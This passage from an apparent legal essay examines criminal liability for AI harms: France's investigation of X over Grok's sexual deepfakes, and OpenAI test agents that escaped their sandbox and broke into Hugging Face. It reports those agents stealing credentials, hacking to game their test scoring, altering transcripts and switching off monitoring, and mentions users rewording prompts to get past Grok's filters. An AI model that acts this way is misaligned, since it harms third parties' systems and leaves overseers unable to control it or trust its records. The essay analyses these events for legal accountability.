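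In November 2025 Grok posted French text questioning the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. Prosecutors then added Holocaust denial and complicity in possessing and distributing child abuse images to the case, according to Reuters' *Why are French prosecutors investigating Elon Musk's X?*. The child abuse charge came weeks before the flood of Grok images, so it must originally have concerned something else, presumably pictures that users had uploaded themselves. On 2 January 2026 Bothorel and another member of parliament, Arthur Delaporte, reported thousands of Grok's sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people). itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében* reported that day that prosecutors had added these to the case.

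Investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, with the European police agency Europol present. According to the law firm DDG, they wanted to seize data on content moderation, technical information about the algorithms, material on Grok, and internal documents on governance and decision-making. The documents on decision-making matter most to a criminal case because they can show who made a choice about Grok. X denied any wrongdoing, and Musk called the search a "political attack".

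Prosecutors also summoned Musk and Yaccarino to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither attended. In France, a person who attends such an interview is a suspect but may leave at any time. The prosecutors told Agence France-Presse that they had "taken note" of the absences, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026). Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, thought that Musk's lawyers would have been foolish to let him attend.

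### Investigating judges and formal suspects

On 6 May 2026 the Paris prosecutors referred the X case to investigating judges. Prosecutors and police handle most French investigations themselves, but in complicated cases the prosecutor can ask for an investigating judge, who is independent of the prosecutor's office and must look for evidence both for and against a suspect. The judge can order searches and expert reports and issue arrest warrants, but may investigate only the facts the prosecutor has referred.

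In a *mise en examen*, an investigating judge makes a person or company a formal suspect. The judge needs serious or consistent evidence that the suspect likely took part in the offence, as perpetrator or accomplice, and must normally let the suspect respond first. English-language reports often translate the term as "charged", which is too strong. The suspect's lawyers gain the right to read the file, ask for further inquiries and challenge the decision. If the evidence is weaker, the judge can question the person as an "assisted witness", who has a lawyer but is not a formal suspect. When the investigation ends, the judge either orders a trial or closes the case.

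The prosecutors asked the judges to summon Musk, Yaccarino and the three companies for this purpose. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), if they did not come, the judges could issue a warrant that would itself amount to *mise en examen*. Musk could therefore become a formal suspect, and eventually be tried, without travelling to France. If he did go, police could arrest him under the warrant. In August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, founder of the messaging service Telegram, as he got off his plane near Paris. Uren points out that Durov is a French citizen, whereas Musk is American and has his government's support.

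By early December 2026 nobody had announced a *mise en examen* or a warrant. The main public development was a book by Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the cybercrime section and who also led the Durov case. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, reported in August that she uses the book to call for Musk's *mise en examen*. Her office had already requested this in May, so the book made no difference to the procedure. But arguing an open case in a book makes it easier for X to claim that the case is political.

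### The charges that concern Grok

Beccuau (2026), the public prosecutor of Paris, lists nine alleged offences in the 7 May announcement. Six concern data, private correspondence, the algorithm, or running a platform for illegal transactions. The other three relate to Grok's output.

One suspected offence is complicity in possessing sexual images of minors and in distributing them as an organised group. French law covers any "representation" of a minor, so an AI image can qualify even if the child does not exist. Distribution by an organised group carries up to ten years in prison, but the prosecutors would have to prove that people joined together to prepare such offences. That definition fits a ring of abusers much better than a company whose image tool had many lawful uses. Without proof of an organised group, the charge can still stand, but the possible sentence is lower.

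Another charge is publishing algorithm-generated sexual content that reproduces a person's image without their consent. Parliament created this offence in 2024, with penalties of up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, or three years and €75,000 when the publication is online. The prosecutors allege the publishing itself rather than complicity in it, which fits what happened on X because the pictures appeared on an account the company ran.

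X's lawyers would probably answer that the user chose the photograph and asked for the change, and that X only hosted the result. European law protects a host from liability for its users' content as long as the host does not know that the content is illegal, or removes it promptly once it does. That protection suits a photograph that a user uploaded much better than a picture that the group's own system made. *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) repeats unconfirmed press reports that magistrates might stop treating X as a host altogether and treat it as a co-author of its users' offences. They would not need to reclassify X in this way to deal with Grok's pictures.

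The harder element is intent. The offence requires that somebody whose state of mind counts as the company's knew the account was publishing sexual images of people who had not agreed to them. Nobody at X looked at 4.4 million pictures before they went online, so the judges would have to decide whether it is enough to know that the account was posting such images by the thousand. If they required knowledge of each image, a company could escape the offence by automating its publishing, which Parliament is unlikely to have wanted.

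The last of the three charges is denial of crimes against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok, under the press law of 1881. That law excludes companies from criminal liability, so only a human being can be guilty. The person primarily liable is the publication director, who answers for what a newspaper or website publishes. For online messages, the director is normally liable only if the message existed in fixed form before publication, and a chatbot's reply goes online as soon as the model has produced it. As with Van der Goot's Twitter bot, nobody had written the post or read it beforehand. Maruf recalls in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* that the company had already apologised at length in 2025 for a series of violent and antisemitic posts by Grok, which it blamed on a system update. That earlier warning is better evidence of carelessness than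 of a wish to deny the Holocaust, so this is probably the weakest of the three charges.

The announcement does not specify who is suspected of which offences. Yaccarino left X in July 2025, before the posts about Auschwitz and well before the flood of images, so it is hard to see how she could be held responsible for either. The older allegations about data, the algorithm and images that users uploaded are more likely to concern her.

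### What a French accomplice must know

Under Article 121-7 of the French penal code, anyone who knowingly helps another person prepare or commit an offence is an accomplice. This requires a human offender, so it does not apply when only a chatbot did the act, as in R's case. On X there usually was one, because a user who asked Grok for a sexual picture of a child was himself committing a crime.

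An accomplice must normally have acted. Failing to prevent a crime is not enough, except in some cases where the person had the duty and the power to stop it. The prosecutors can point to actions here because xAI built the image tool, X's users could reach it through a public account, and both companies kept it running.

Under French law, a person can be an accomplice to a crime without wanting it to happen. In 2021 France's highest criminal court, the Cour de cassation, considered the cement company Lafarge, whose Syrian subsidiary had allegedly paid millions of dollars to armed groups, including Islamic State, to keep a factory open. The court held that Lafarge could be an accomplice to crimes against humanity even if it acted for commercial reasons and did not share the killers' aims. It was enough that the company knew they were committing or about to commit such crimes and made this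 easier. Under this rule, unlike Florida's, a manager who kept an image tool running purely for the revenue could be guilty if he knew what he was helping with.

Unlike Lafarge, which allegedly paid an organisation whose whole business was crime, xAI offered its tool to the public. As in OpenAI's case, knowing in general that some customers will misuse a product is unlikely to be enough. The prosecutors need to show that xAI had more specific knowledge while it could still have acted on it.

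### Facts that could show knowledge

In most of the corporate cases, investigators had to search files to learn what managers knew. Much of the evidence about Grok, however, is public because Musk and his companies posted it. Prosecutors describe Musk as X's manager both in fact and in law, so under article 121-2 of the penal code the companies may be liable for what he did and knew as their representative.

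The evidence for 2025 is fairly general. xAI released a "Spicy Mode" for explicit images and videos that August, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. The company plainly wanted customers for sexual pictures, but not necessarily for pictures made without the subject's consent. On 31 December Musk shared the picture of himself in a bikini and another that put a woman's undressed body on a SpaceX rocket. He also answered "perfect" to a picture that Grok had made of him, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*. So he knew that Grok would publicly undress people in pictures on request. But he was a consenting adult, so the pictures of him do not show that he knew Grok was doing this to anyone else.

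It is much harder for X to claim ignorance from 3 January. The Paris prosecutors had announced their inquiry the day before, and Reuters was reporting "sexualized images of women and minors". X's safety team published its first response the same day. It warned that users who prompted Grok to make child abuse material risked suspension and legal consequences, but announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). The warning shows that X knew some users were trying to make such material.

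The image tool stayed open to everybody on X for another five days. At the average rate for the period, Grok would have posted about 2.4 million more images in that time, roughly a million of them sexualised pictures of women. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced in a post that engagement was the highest in the company's history. Bier did not mention the images, but a prosecutor would use the post to suggest why the company had not acted sooner.

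On 8 January X restricted image-making on Grok's account to paying users. This cut the number of images considerably and made users easier to identify through their payment cards, but it also meant that X was charging for a feature it knew people were using illegally. About a week later X stopped the account from showing real people in bikinis and similar clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then showed people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits instead, and the app and website still made sexual images in private. These choices are the best public evidence of knowledge, because by then the company was deciding which uses to stop and which to leave available.

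Musk's defence on images of children is more specific. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* quotes his January post: "I am not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." If a court believed him, knowing about images of adults in bikinis would not make him an accomplice to offences involving child abuse images. But an image of a child can be pornographic without nudity, so his denial does not cover the whole charge.

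Internal company instructions would be better evidence than posts. On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X Corp. and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had bought xAI in February. According to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), a summary of a Wired article, the complaints quote safety instructions to "presume good faith" and to remember that "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily mean a minor. That is a reasonable way to read many requests, since "girl" often means an adult woman. But when somebody asks for a sexual version of a photograph, it resolves doubt about the subject's age in favour of making the picture. A French judge would want to know who wrote the instructions, when and why. So far the states have only alleged this in civil suits.

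The Paris prosecutors have a more ambitious theory, that somebody may have staged the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing planned for June 2026. They wrote to the US Justice Department and the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, to suggest this (Fortune, 2026). If true, the theory would prove far more than knowledge. But the prosecutors have published no evidence for it, and the known facts fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the company welcomed the traffic and was slow to give it up.

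### The American refusal

Most of the people and files that could settle these questions are in the United States. France made several requests for mutual legal assistance, the procedure by which one state asks another to collect evidence for its criminal case. The US Justice Department refused them in a two-page letter dated 17 April 2026, three days before the interviews. The Wall Street Journal saw the letter, and Reuters reported its main argument, that France was using criminal law to regulate "a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions" contrary to the First Amendment. According to Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026), the officials also wrote that the requests were an attempt to "entangle" the United States in a politically charged prosecution. An xAI official thanked the department for rejecting an effort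 "to compel our CEO and several employees to sit for interviews".

The Paris prosecutors replied that they knew nothing of the letter and that the French constitution guarantees the separation of powers and an independent judiciary, according to *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (Sultan and Hummel, 2026). They added that they could continue without the executives. Their reply answered the accusation of political motives but not the argument about free speech.

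That argument applies to only part of the case. American law protects Holocaust denial, and a government inquiry into whether a platform's ranking of posts is politically biased would face serious constitutional objections in the United States. But the First Amendment does not protect sexual abuse images of real children, and publishing some of the deepfakes would also be a federal crime under the Take It Down Act. The treaty between the two countries allows a refusal when the offence is political or when helping would damage essential national interests, and neither reason applies easily to images of undressed children. The department could have refused to help with the algorithm inquiry but still helped with the images. The French prosecutors made a complete refusal easier by putting everything into one case, and a separate request about images of children would be harder to turn down.

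Without American help, French judges cannot compel engineers in California to explain why the image tool had the limits it did. They probably also cannot obtain staff emails and chat messages from the first week of January, unless copies turned up in the Paris offices. The same is probably true of pre-launch test results, the record of changes to Grok's safety instructions, and logs of the requests its filters blocked. These records would show whether anyone had predicted the problem or proposed closing the tool earlier.

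The judges still have the public posts, the pictures, the testimony of the people pictured, and whatever investigators seized in February. French criminal courts accept almost any kind of evidence, so documents that come out in American civil suits could be useful too. The French authorities had already shared parts of their file with the attorneys general of California and New York, and similar cooperation could eventually bring material to France. New European production orders may help the judges obtain users' data, but not a company's internal discussions.

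Uren thinks the outcome in Paris hardly matters, because the European Union can punish X under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The European Commission fined X €120 million under that law in December 2025 for transparency failures. But the US government objects to this route as well. On 24 September 2026, the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) announced an application to support X and Musk in their challenge to the decision before an EU court. A fine over transparency also would not establish whether anyone had committed a crime against the women in the pictures.

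### xAI sues a user

In July 2026 xAI sued a Grok user, Terry Harwood, in a federal court in Texas, seeking to hold him responsible for sexual images it says he made with the system. Police had arrested Harwood, a 67-year-old from South Carolina, and three other men earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The company alleges that he opened accounts under false identities, uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children, and reworded requests that Grok's filters had blocked until he got sexual images. Harwood has not publicly responded to the suit. xAI is seeking damages and an order banning him from the service. It also relies on its terms of service, which require users to cover the company's costs if other people sue it over what those users made.

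xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". On the user's guilt it is right. If its account is accurate, Harwood chose the photographs, knew that Grok's rules forbade the pictures and kept trying. The refusals also help the company. A manager who had installed filters that usually worked could say truthfully that he had tried to prevent such images.

However, the company can be guilty even if a user is too. A judgment that Harwood made child abuse images with Grok would establish the first thing that a French prosecutor has to prove against an accomplice. The remaining question would be what the company knew, and xAI's own complaint contains some of the evidence. It describes a user who was able to keep making requests after the system had recognised them as forbidden. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* dates his alleged conduct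 from 8 December 2025 to 18 February 2026, so he allegedly continued for a month after X had announced its restrictions. The company can argue, as Uber might have, that only software saw the refusals and no employee knew. That argument fails if a reviewer saw them and left the accounts open.

Harwood is also an unusual user to base the argument on. In the first week of January, people asked Grok's public account for bikini images in plain words, and it posted them. Even Harwood only rephrased his requests, according to xAI. Tech Brew compares the suit with one that Microsoft brought in 2024 against a group that had allegedly used stolen access keys to misuse an image generator, and notes that there is no evidence of hacking in Harwood's case. A company has a weaker excuse when users can get past its safeguards by rewording a request than when they have to hack its system.

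In a lawsuit by victims, a Wyoming girl alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make 7,000 sexual images from one photograph, taken when she was 11. The complaint alleges that Grok did not flag his requests as harmful, according to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026). It also alleges that xAI reported him to NCMEC but sent only the innocent original photograph, and then did not answer when police asked for the generated images and the internet address that would have identified him. He killed himself in March after police had found the pictures. In a suit reported in March, three plaintiffs from Tennessee make the broader claim that xAI knowingly designed the tool to let people make explicit images from photographs of others (Dey, 2026, *Tennessee minors sue Musk's xAI, alleging Grok generated sexual images of them*). No court has tested these allegations.

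xAI's answer to such claims is its record of reporting. Its complaint against Harwood counts 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to NCMEC in 2026 and at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, although arrests take time and many users live abroad. Virginia and Oregon allege that tens of thousands of xAI's reports were incomplete, and that NCMEC could do nothing with them in 90 per cent of cases. NCMEC itself had said that xAI's reports improved in early 2026, so the two accounts may partly concern different months. An investigator could test them by taking a sample of the reports and checking whether each contained the generated image, the request and the user's internet address. A company that regards the user as the criminal has every reason to send the police all three.

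## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to do this, whereas every picture on Grok's account began with a user's request. OpenAI had built the agents and was running the test, so the possible suspects are the company and its staff. The company also held most of the evidence.

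### How each company found out

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that an autonomous AI system ran from start to finish. Staff first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. They then ran a model that anyone can download on their own computers. Within hours they had a timeline, a list of the credentials involved and a way to separate real damage from decoys.

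Hugging Face still did not know who had attacked it or which model the attacker had used. A victim's logs show what an intruder did on the victim's computers, but here the records identifying the intruder were in OpenAI's files.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 19 July, a security alert about OpenAI's own network led its staff to the agents. The staff connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public. The company deserves credit for disclosing this so quickly. If it had kept quiet, police would have had to trace the attack through other online services, and they might never have reached OpenAI.

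OpenAI (2026) at first described one incident during one test. A week later it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, the company traced the trouble to May, when agents that were supposed to work separately had begun leaving messages for one another on an improvised message board. An OpenAI team had noticed this in late May, and had also noticed agents reaching the internet when they should not have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to the message board. The staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the test.

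In early July the agents' activity took one of OpenAI's internal services offline. Security staff repaired it and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the people leading this response did not know about the message board, and has conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The repair also wiped the board. Nothing suggests anyone meant to destroy evidence, but investigators may have to reconstruct the earlier messages from the agents' own transcripts.

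### What outsiders added

OpenAI brought in outsiders to check its work. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a separate 91-page report on the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

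The transcripts showed METR and Redwood that the agents could already produce answers to the test, and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI had thought in July that they broke in to steal the answers.

But OpenAI had asked the two groups to study only 7 to 13 July. That week includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the sighting in late May, the alert of 27 June or the start of the response on 5 July. The most independent report therefore covers the agents in depth but not the period when OpenAI's employees received the early warnings. The reason for the limit may be innocent, since the groups were studying the models and had little time. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) reports that the groups worked for six days and relied heavily on AI tools, which sometimes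 missed evidence or made confident mistakes. The agents had also altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the groups examined.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found in September that the agents had been probing Hugging Face since May. On 13 May the agents took over two users' accounts and sent malformed files to the site's servers, according to The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026). Experts thought this looked like an attempt to map the site's defences, though it does not seem to have led to a break-in at that stage.

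OpenAI's August report had disclosed only that an agent used one user's stolen credential to open a file related to biology. The company replied that it had already disclosed aspects of the May events and had told Hugging Face privately. That may be true, but the theft of one credential is much less alarming than an attempt to find a way into the whole site. The timeline in OpenAI's August summary also lists no internet access before 26 May, yet the agents could not have probed Hugging Face on 13 May without it. An investigator would need to ask whether those agents were working in a test environment where OpenAI allowed internet access.

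Outsiders found other incidents. Agents allegedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May, and OpenAI officials learned of it weeks before the public did, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. OpenAI disputes claims that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. In a second incident, involving the public software package library RubyGems, OpenAI's staff made the connection to their own agents only after an outside group had published its findings, according to 李's *OpenAI AI智能体5月就疑似“探测”Hugging Face*, a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting. That late discovery helps the company in a criminal case, because people cannot intend something they do not know about. The wiki incident could hurt the company, but only if somebody at OpenAI knew about it before the July attack.

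### When the suspect runs the investigation

After the Hugging Face attack, the suspect company, OpenAI, chose what to publish, whom to bring in and which week they would study. In an ordinary hacking case, police try to seize the suspect's computers before he can decide what to show them.

The most important omission is the prompt, the instructions that OpenAI's staff gave the agents at the start of the test, which Forlini notes OpenAI did not publish. It would show whether the staff told the agents to keep to the test or to solve it by any means. In one extract that OpenAI published, an agent's reasoning includes the words "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF" (HF is Hugging Face). This suggests that the instructions covered only a practice target, which supports OpenAI, but OpenAI selected the extract.

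OpenAI also published facts that hurt it, such as the sighting in May. American rules of evidence allow prosecutors to use a company's own statements against it, so they could put the August report before a jury. They would find it harder to get notes of interviews between OpenAI's lawyers and its staff, because in 1981 the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can protect such conversations. The privilege does not cover the facts discussed, so investigators can still obtain the alerts and logs and question the same employees.

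In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' records and provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defence (Ticong, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*). Police can get a search warrant for such records, but a victim can only ask for them. METR has proposed that AI companies log such incidents and submit the most serious to independent investigation (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR mainly wants to know what drove the agents, but investigators would also have to interview the company's staff and read their messages for the findings to be useful in a criminal case.

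### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and in doing so obtains information from a protected computer.

The Act's definition of a person includes companies, so prosecutors could charge OpenAI. They would first have to show that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers, although no employee did so directly. The best precedent is *United States v. Morris*. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled computers around the country. He had not picked the machines or meant to disable them, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. By the same reasoning, an agent's entry into a computer can count as access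 by OpenAI.

The next three elements are easy to establish. Hugging Face lets the public browse and upload files, but it had not authorised anyone to use other people's credentials or read its internal datasets. "Protected computer" covers practically any machine connected to the internet. Hugging Face found that the intruder had gained access to internal datasets and several credentials, which count as information.

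The remaining element is "intentionally", which replaced "knowingly" in 1986 because Congress did not want the offence to cover careless or mistaken intrusions. Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to stay inside the test. Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. By OpenAI's account, its staff did not link the agents to the attack until 20 July, after Hugging Face had stopped it.

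The Act makes it an offence to damage a computer recklessly, but only if the access was intentional. The decision of 27 June to let the test continue may be good evidence of recklessness, but no federal hacking offence covers reckless access.

Pooling what different employees knew, as the court allowed in the Bank of New England case, does not solve the problem either. Together, the people who dealt with the agents in May, June and early July knew that the agents were escaping their limits and reaching the internet. That does not amount to knowing that agents were entering other people's accounts, unless somebody at OpenAI had already learned about the stolen credential of 13 May. A federal investigator should first establish when anyone there learned of it. If an employee knew by June and the tests continued unchanged, OpenAI would find it much harder to call the July attack a surprise.

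Hugging Face would have the same difficulty in a civil suit under the Act, because it would have to prove a violation. The Act also rules out civil suits over the negligent design of software.

### Employees, agents and repeated incidents

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in the autumn that if the published accounts said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent", they would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) used Ohm's remark as the starting point for interviews with lawyers and former officials.

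Ohm is right about how the documents read. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", and another noted that it was "outside intended scope" before concluding "We should continue". An employee who wrote that in an email and then broke in would have almost no defence. But replacing the word "agent" also assumes a mental element that the real case lacks. Uthmeier did the same when he said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person.

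OpenAI might have a defence even if human employees had broken into Hugging Face. Under the 1909 rule, an employee's crime counts as the company's only if he meant at least partly to benefit the company. An employee who broke into another company to cheat on his own employer's test would be deceiving his employer, so prosecutors would have to argue that he also wanted OpenAI's model to look good.

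Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present Act. He also doubted that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to apply the same way to any technology. Bailey seems right about the present law, but his doubt about amendment is less convincing, because Congress could punish reckless access by any program without mentioning AI.

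Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, replied that only the first company to have such an incident could claim ignorance, and that after a second, third or fourth, the next would be at least "knowing". This is a serious argument, given how many incidents have come to light, but it has the same weakness as Florida's case against OpenAI, because knowing about a general risk does not mean knowing about a particular crime. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in the July test alone, so its staff could expect some misbehaviour without knowing that any of the agents would attack Hugging Face.

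The Act also requires intention, not just knowledge. Repeated incidents are much better evidence of recklessness than of intention, because a company that restarts a test after several escapes knows the risk and is taking it anyway. Under a law against reckless access, Kajunju's argument might well be decisive.

### Subpoenas and California's lawsuit

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement agencies, but no federal prosecutor has publicly confirmed a criminal investigation. No Australian authority has either, although Johnson cites a late September Reuters report in which OpenAI said its models had also accessed Australian government systems. Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires the defendant to intend the access and know it is unauthorised. Prosecutors there could try to use the "corporate culture" rule, but they would have to show that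 OpenAI tolerated unauthorised access, not just that it was careless about it.

American states have been more active. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve everything "relating in any way to the July 2026 intrusion", according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The demand was broad given what they knew at the time, but OpenAI could argue that it leaves out the German wiki and perhaps the probing in May, so the states would be wise to send a wider one.

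Alabama issued a subpoena on 21 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October and called its decision to keep testing reckless. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* notes that the evidence for this came from OpenAI's own account.

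California also subpoenaed OpenAI, as Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported, and then accused it of obstructing the inquiry. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered with a 14-page letter and no documents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint as saying that the company supplied blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The two descriptions may concern different stages of the dispute. Neither mentions messages between staff, which a prosecutor would need most.

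The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. The complaint says that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while publicly reporting 27 incidents. The difference could have an innocent explanation, for instance if the larger figure includes agents that broke a rule but never left OpenAI's network. Bonta's office would need the definition used for each count and a list of incidents with the date an employee first learned of each.

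The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, of deceiving the public about its safety, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation.

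These are civil claims. California has its own hacking offence, which requires the defendant to have acted knowingly, and Bonta has not charged anyone with it. But the civil suit could produce the internal records that a criminal case would need. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), so investigators cannot treat a missing alert as proof that nothing happened.

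Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, set up a framework for identifying misbehaving agents, and cooperated with Bonta's office. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, which partly supports his first point. But in a case about recklessness, that point could work against OpenAI, because its managers must have known about a problem that every lab had identified.

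### Proposals to change the law

Legal scholars were working on this gap before the agents attacked Hugging Face. In 2023, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed that the law treat some algorithms as a company's employees. An algorithm would qualify if the company substantially controlled it and substantially benefited from it, and the company would then be liable for the algorithm's misconduct under the rules that already apply to human staff. OpenAI's agents would probably qualify. Employers remain liable for staff who disobey orders, so OpenAI could be liable even if it argued that it had lost control of the agents.

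The first objection is that the employee rule attributes the employee's state of mind to the company, and courts do not recognise a state of mind in software. A judge could infer intent from the agents' written reasoning, but the company would then have a reason to stop recording or reading that reasoning, since it could be used to convict the company. Yet reading it is one of the main ways to catch a misbehaving agent, and OpenAI says it has increased such monitoring since July. Arlen's worry about companies that avoid looking for wrongdoing would apply even more strongly here.

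Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argued in 2024 that AI systems are risky agents without intentions. They proposed that the law judge these systems by objective standards, which it already uses in much of civil law, instead of looking for intent. A court can require reasonable care, for example, or treat an actor as intending the foreseeable results of its conduct. The people and companies behind the system would be responsible for meeting the standard. In OpenAI's case, a court would ask whether a careful company would have let the test continue after 27 June.

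This works well for civil suits, and Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable resembles it. It fits criminal law less well because a conviction normally requires personal fault. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that judges may not instruct jurors to presume that a defendant intended the ordinary consequences of his acts. Congress could create an offence of negligent access instead, but that offence might also cover a student whose badly written program accidentally accesses someone else's server.

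In 2010, Gabriel Hallevy set out three models of criminal liability for AI. In the first, a person uses an AI system as an innocent agent and is guilty of what it does. This model does not apply because nobody used OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. In the second, a programmer or user is liable for an offence that was a natural and probable consequence of their conduct, even if they did not want it. Someone who was already using the system for a crime is guilty of the further offence as though they had intended it. Someone who was careless is guilty only where the law punishes negligence. OpenAI's staff were running a lawful test, so they would fall under the rule for carelessness, and there is no federal offence of negligent hacking.

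Hallevy's third model makes the AI system itself liable. The Hugging Face agents are a better candidate than most, since they took in facts, pursued a goal and produced written reasoning about whether they had permission. But it is unclear whom a court would convict. About 700 agents joined the attack, most of them apparently copies of one model, and many existed only for the length of a test. Punishment would also add little, because by 28 July OpenAI had already deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible. A conviction might even help OpenAI by letting it present the matter as closed.

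Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch examined the case for punishing AI in 2019, focusing on what they called hard AI crime, where a system does something criminal and no person is guilty enough to convict. The Hugging Face attack comes close to this. They concluded that punishing AI is not absurd in principle, since a conviction could express condemnation on behalf of victims and give developers a reason to be careful. But they thought the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, partly because treating a system as a criminal might lead to treating it as a legal person in other ways. They preferred modest changes aimed at people, including new offences for those who misuse AI or develop it carelessly, and a named person responsible for each system.

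The obvious objection to a named person is that a company could give the title to a junior employee who has no power to stop a test. Prosecutors would then charge the person nearest the machine, as they did with Rafaela Vasquez. A legislature could prevent this by requiring a senior manager's signature, as American law does for the financial reports of listed companies.

An offence of careless testing also risks making some developers test less, when tests like OpenAI's are meant to discover dangerous abilities before a model is released. A law could exempt companies that met a set standard for isolating and monitoring the models. Under such a law, a senior manager at OpenAI would have had to sign off before the tests restarted in July, and would have had good reason to ask first what the staff had seen in May and June.

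## Getting the records and proving what the system said

OpenAI chose which of its agents' records to publish after the Hugging Face attack. Police who want a ChatGPT user's records usually have to compel the company to hand them over. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) described the first publicly known American warrant for such records after a court in Maine unsealed it.

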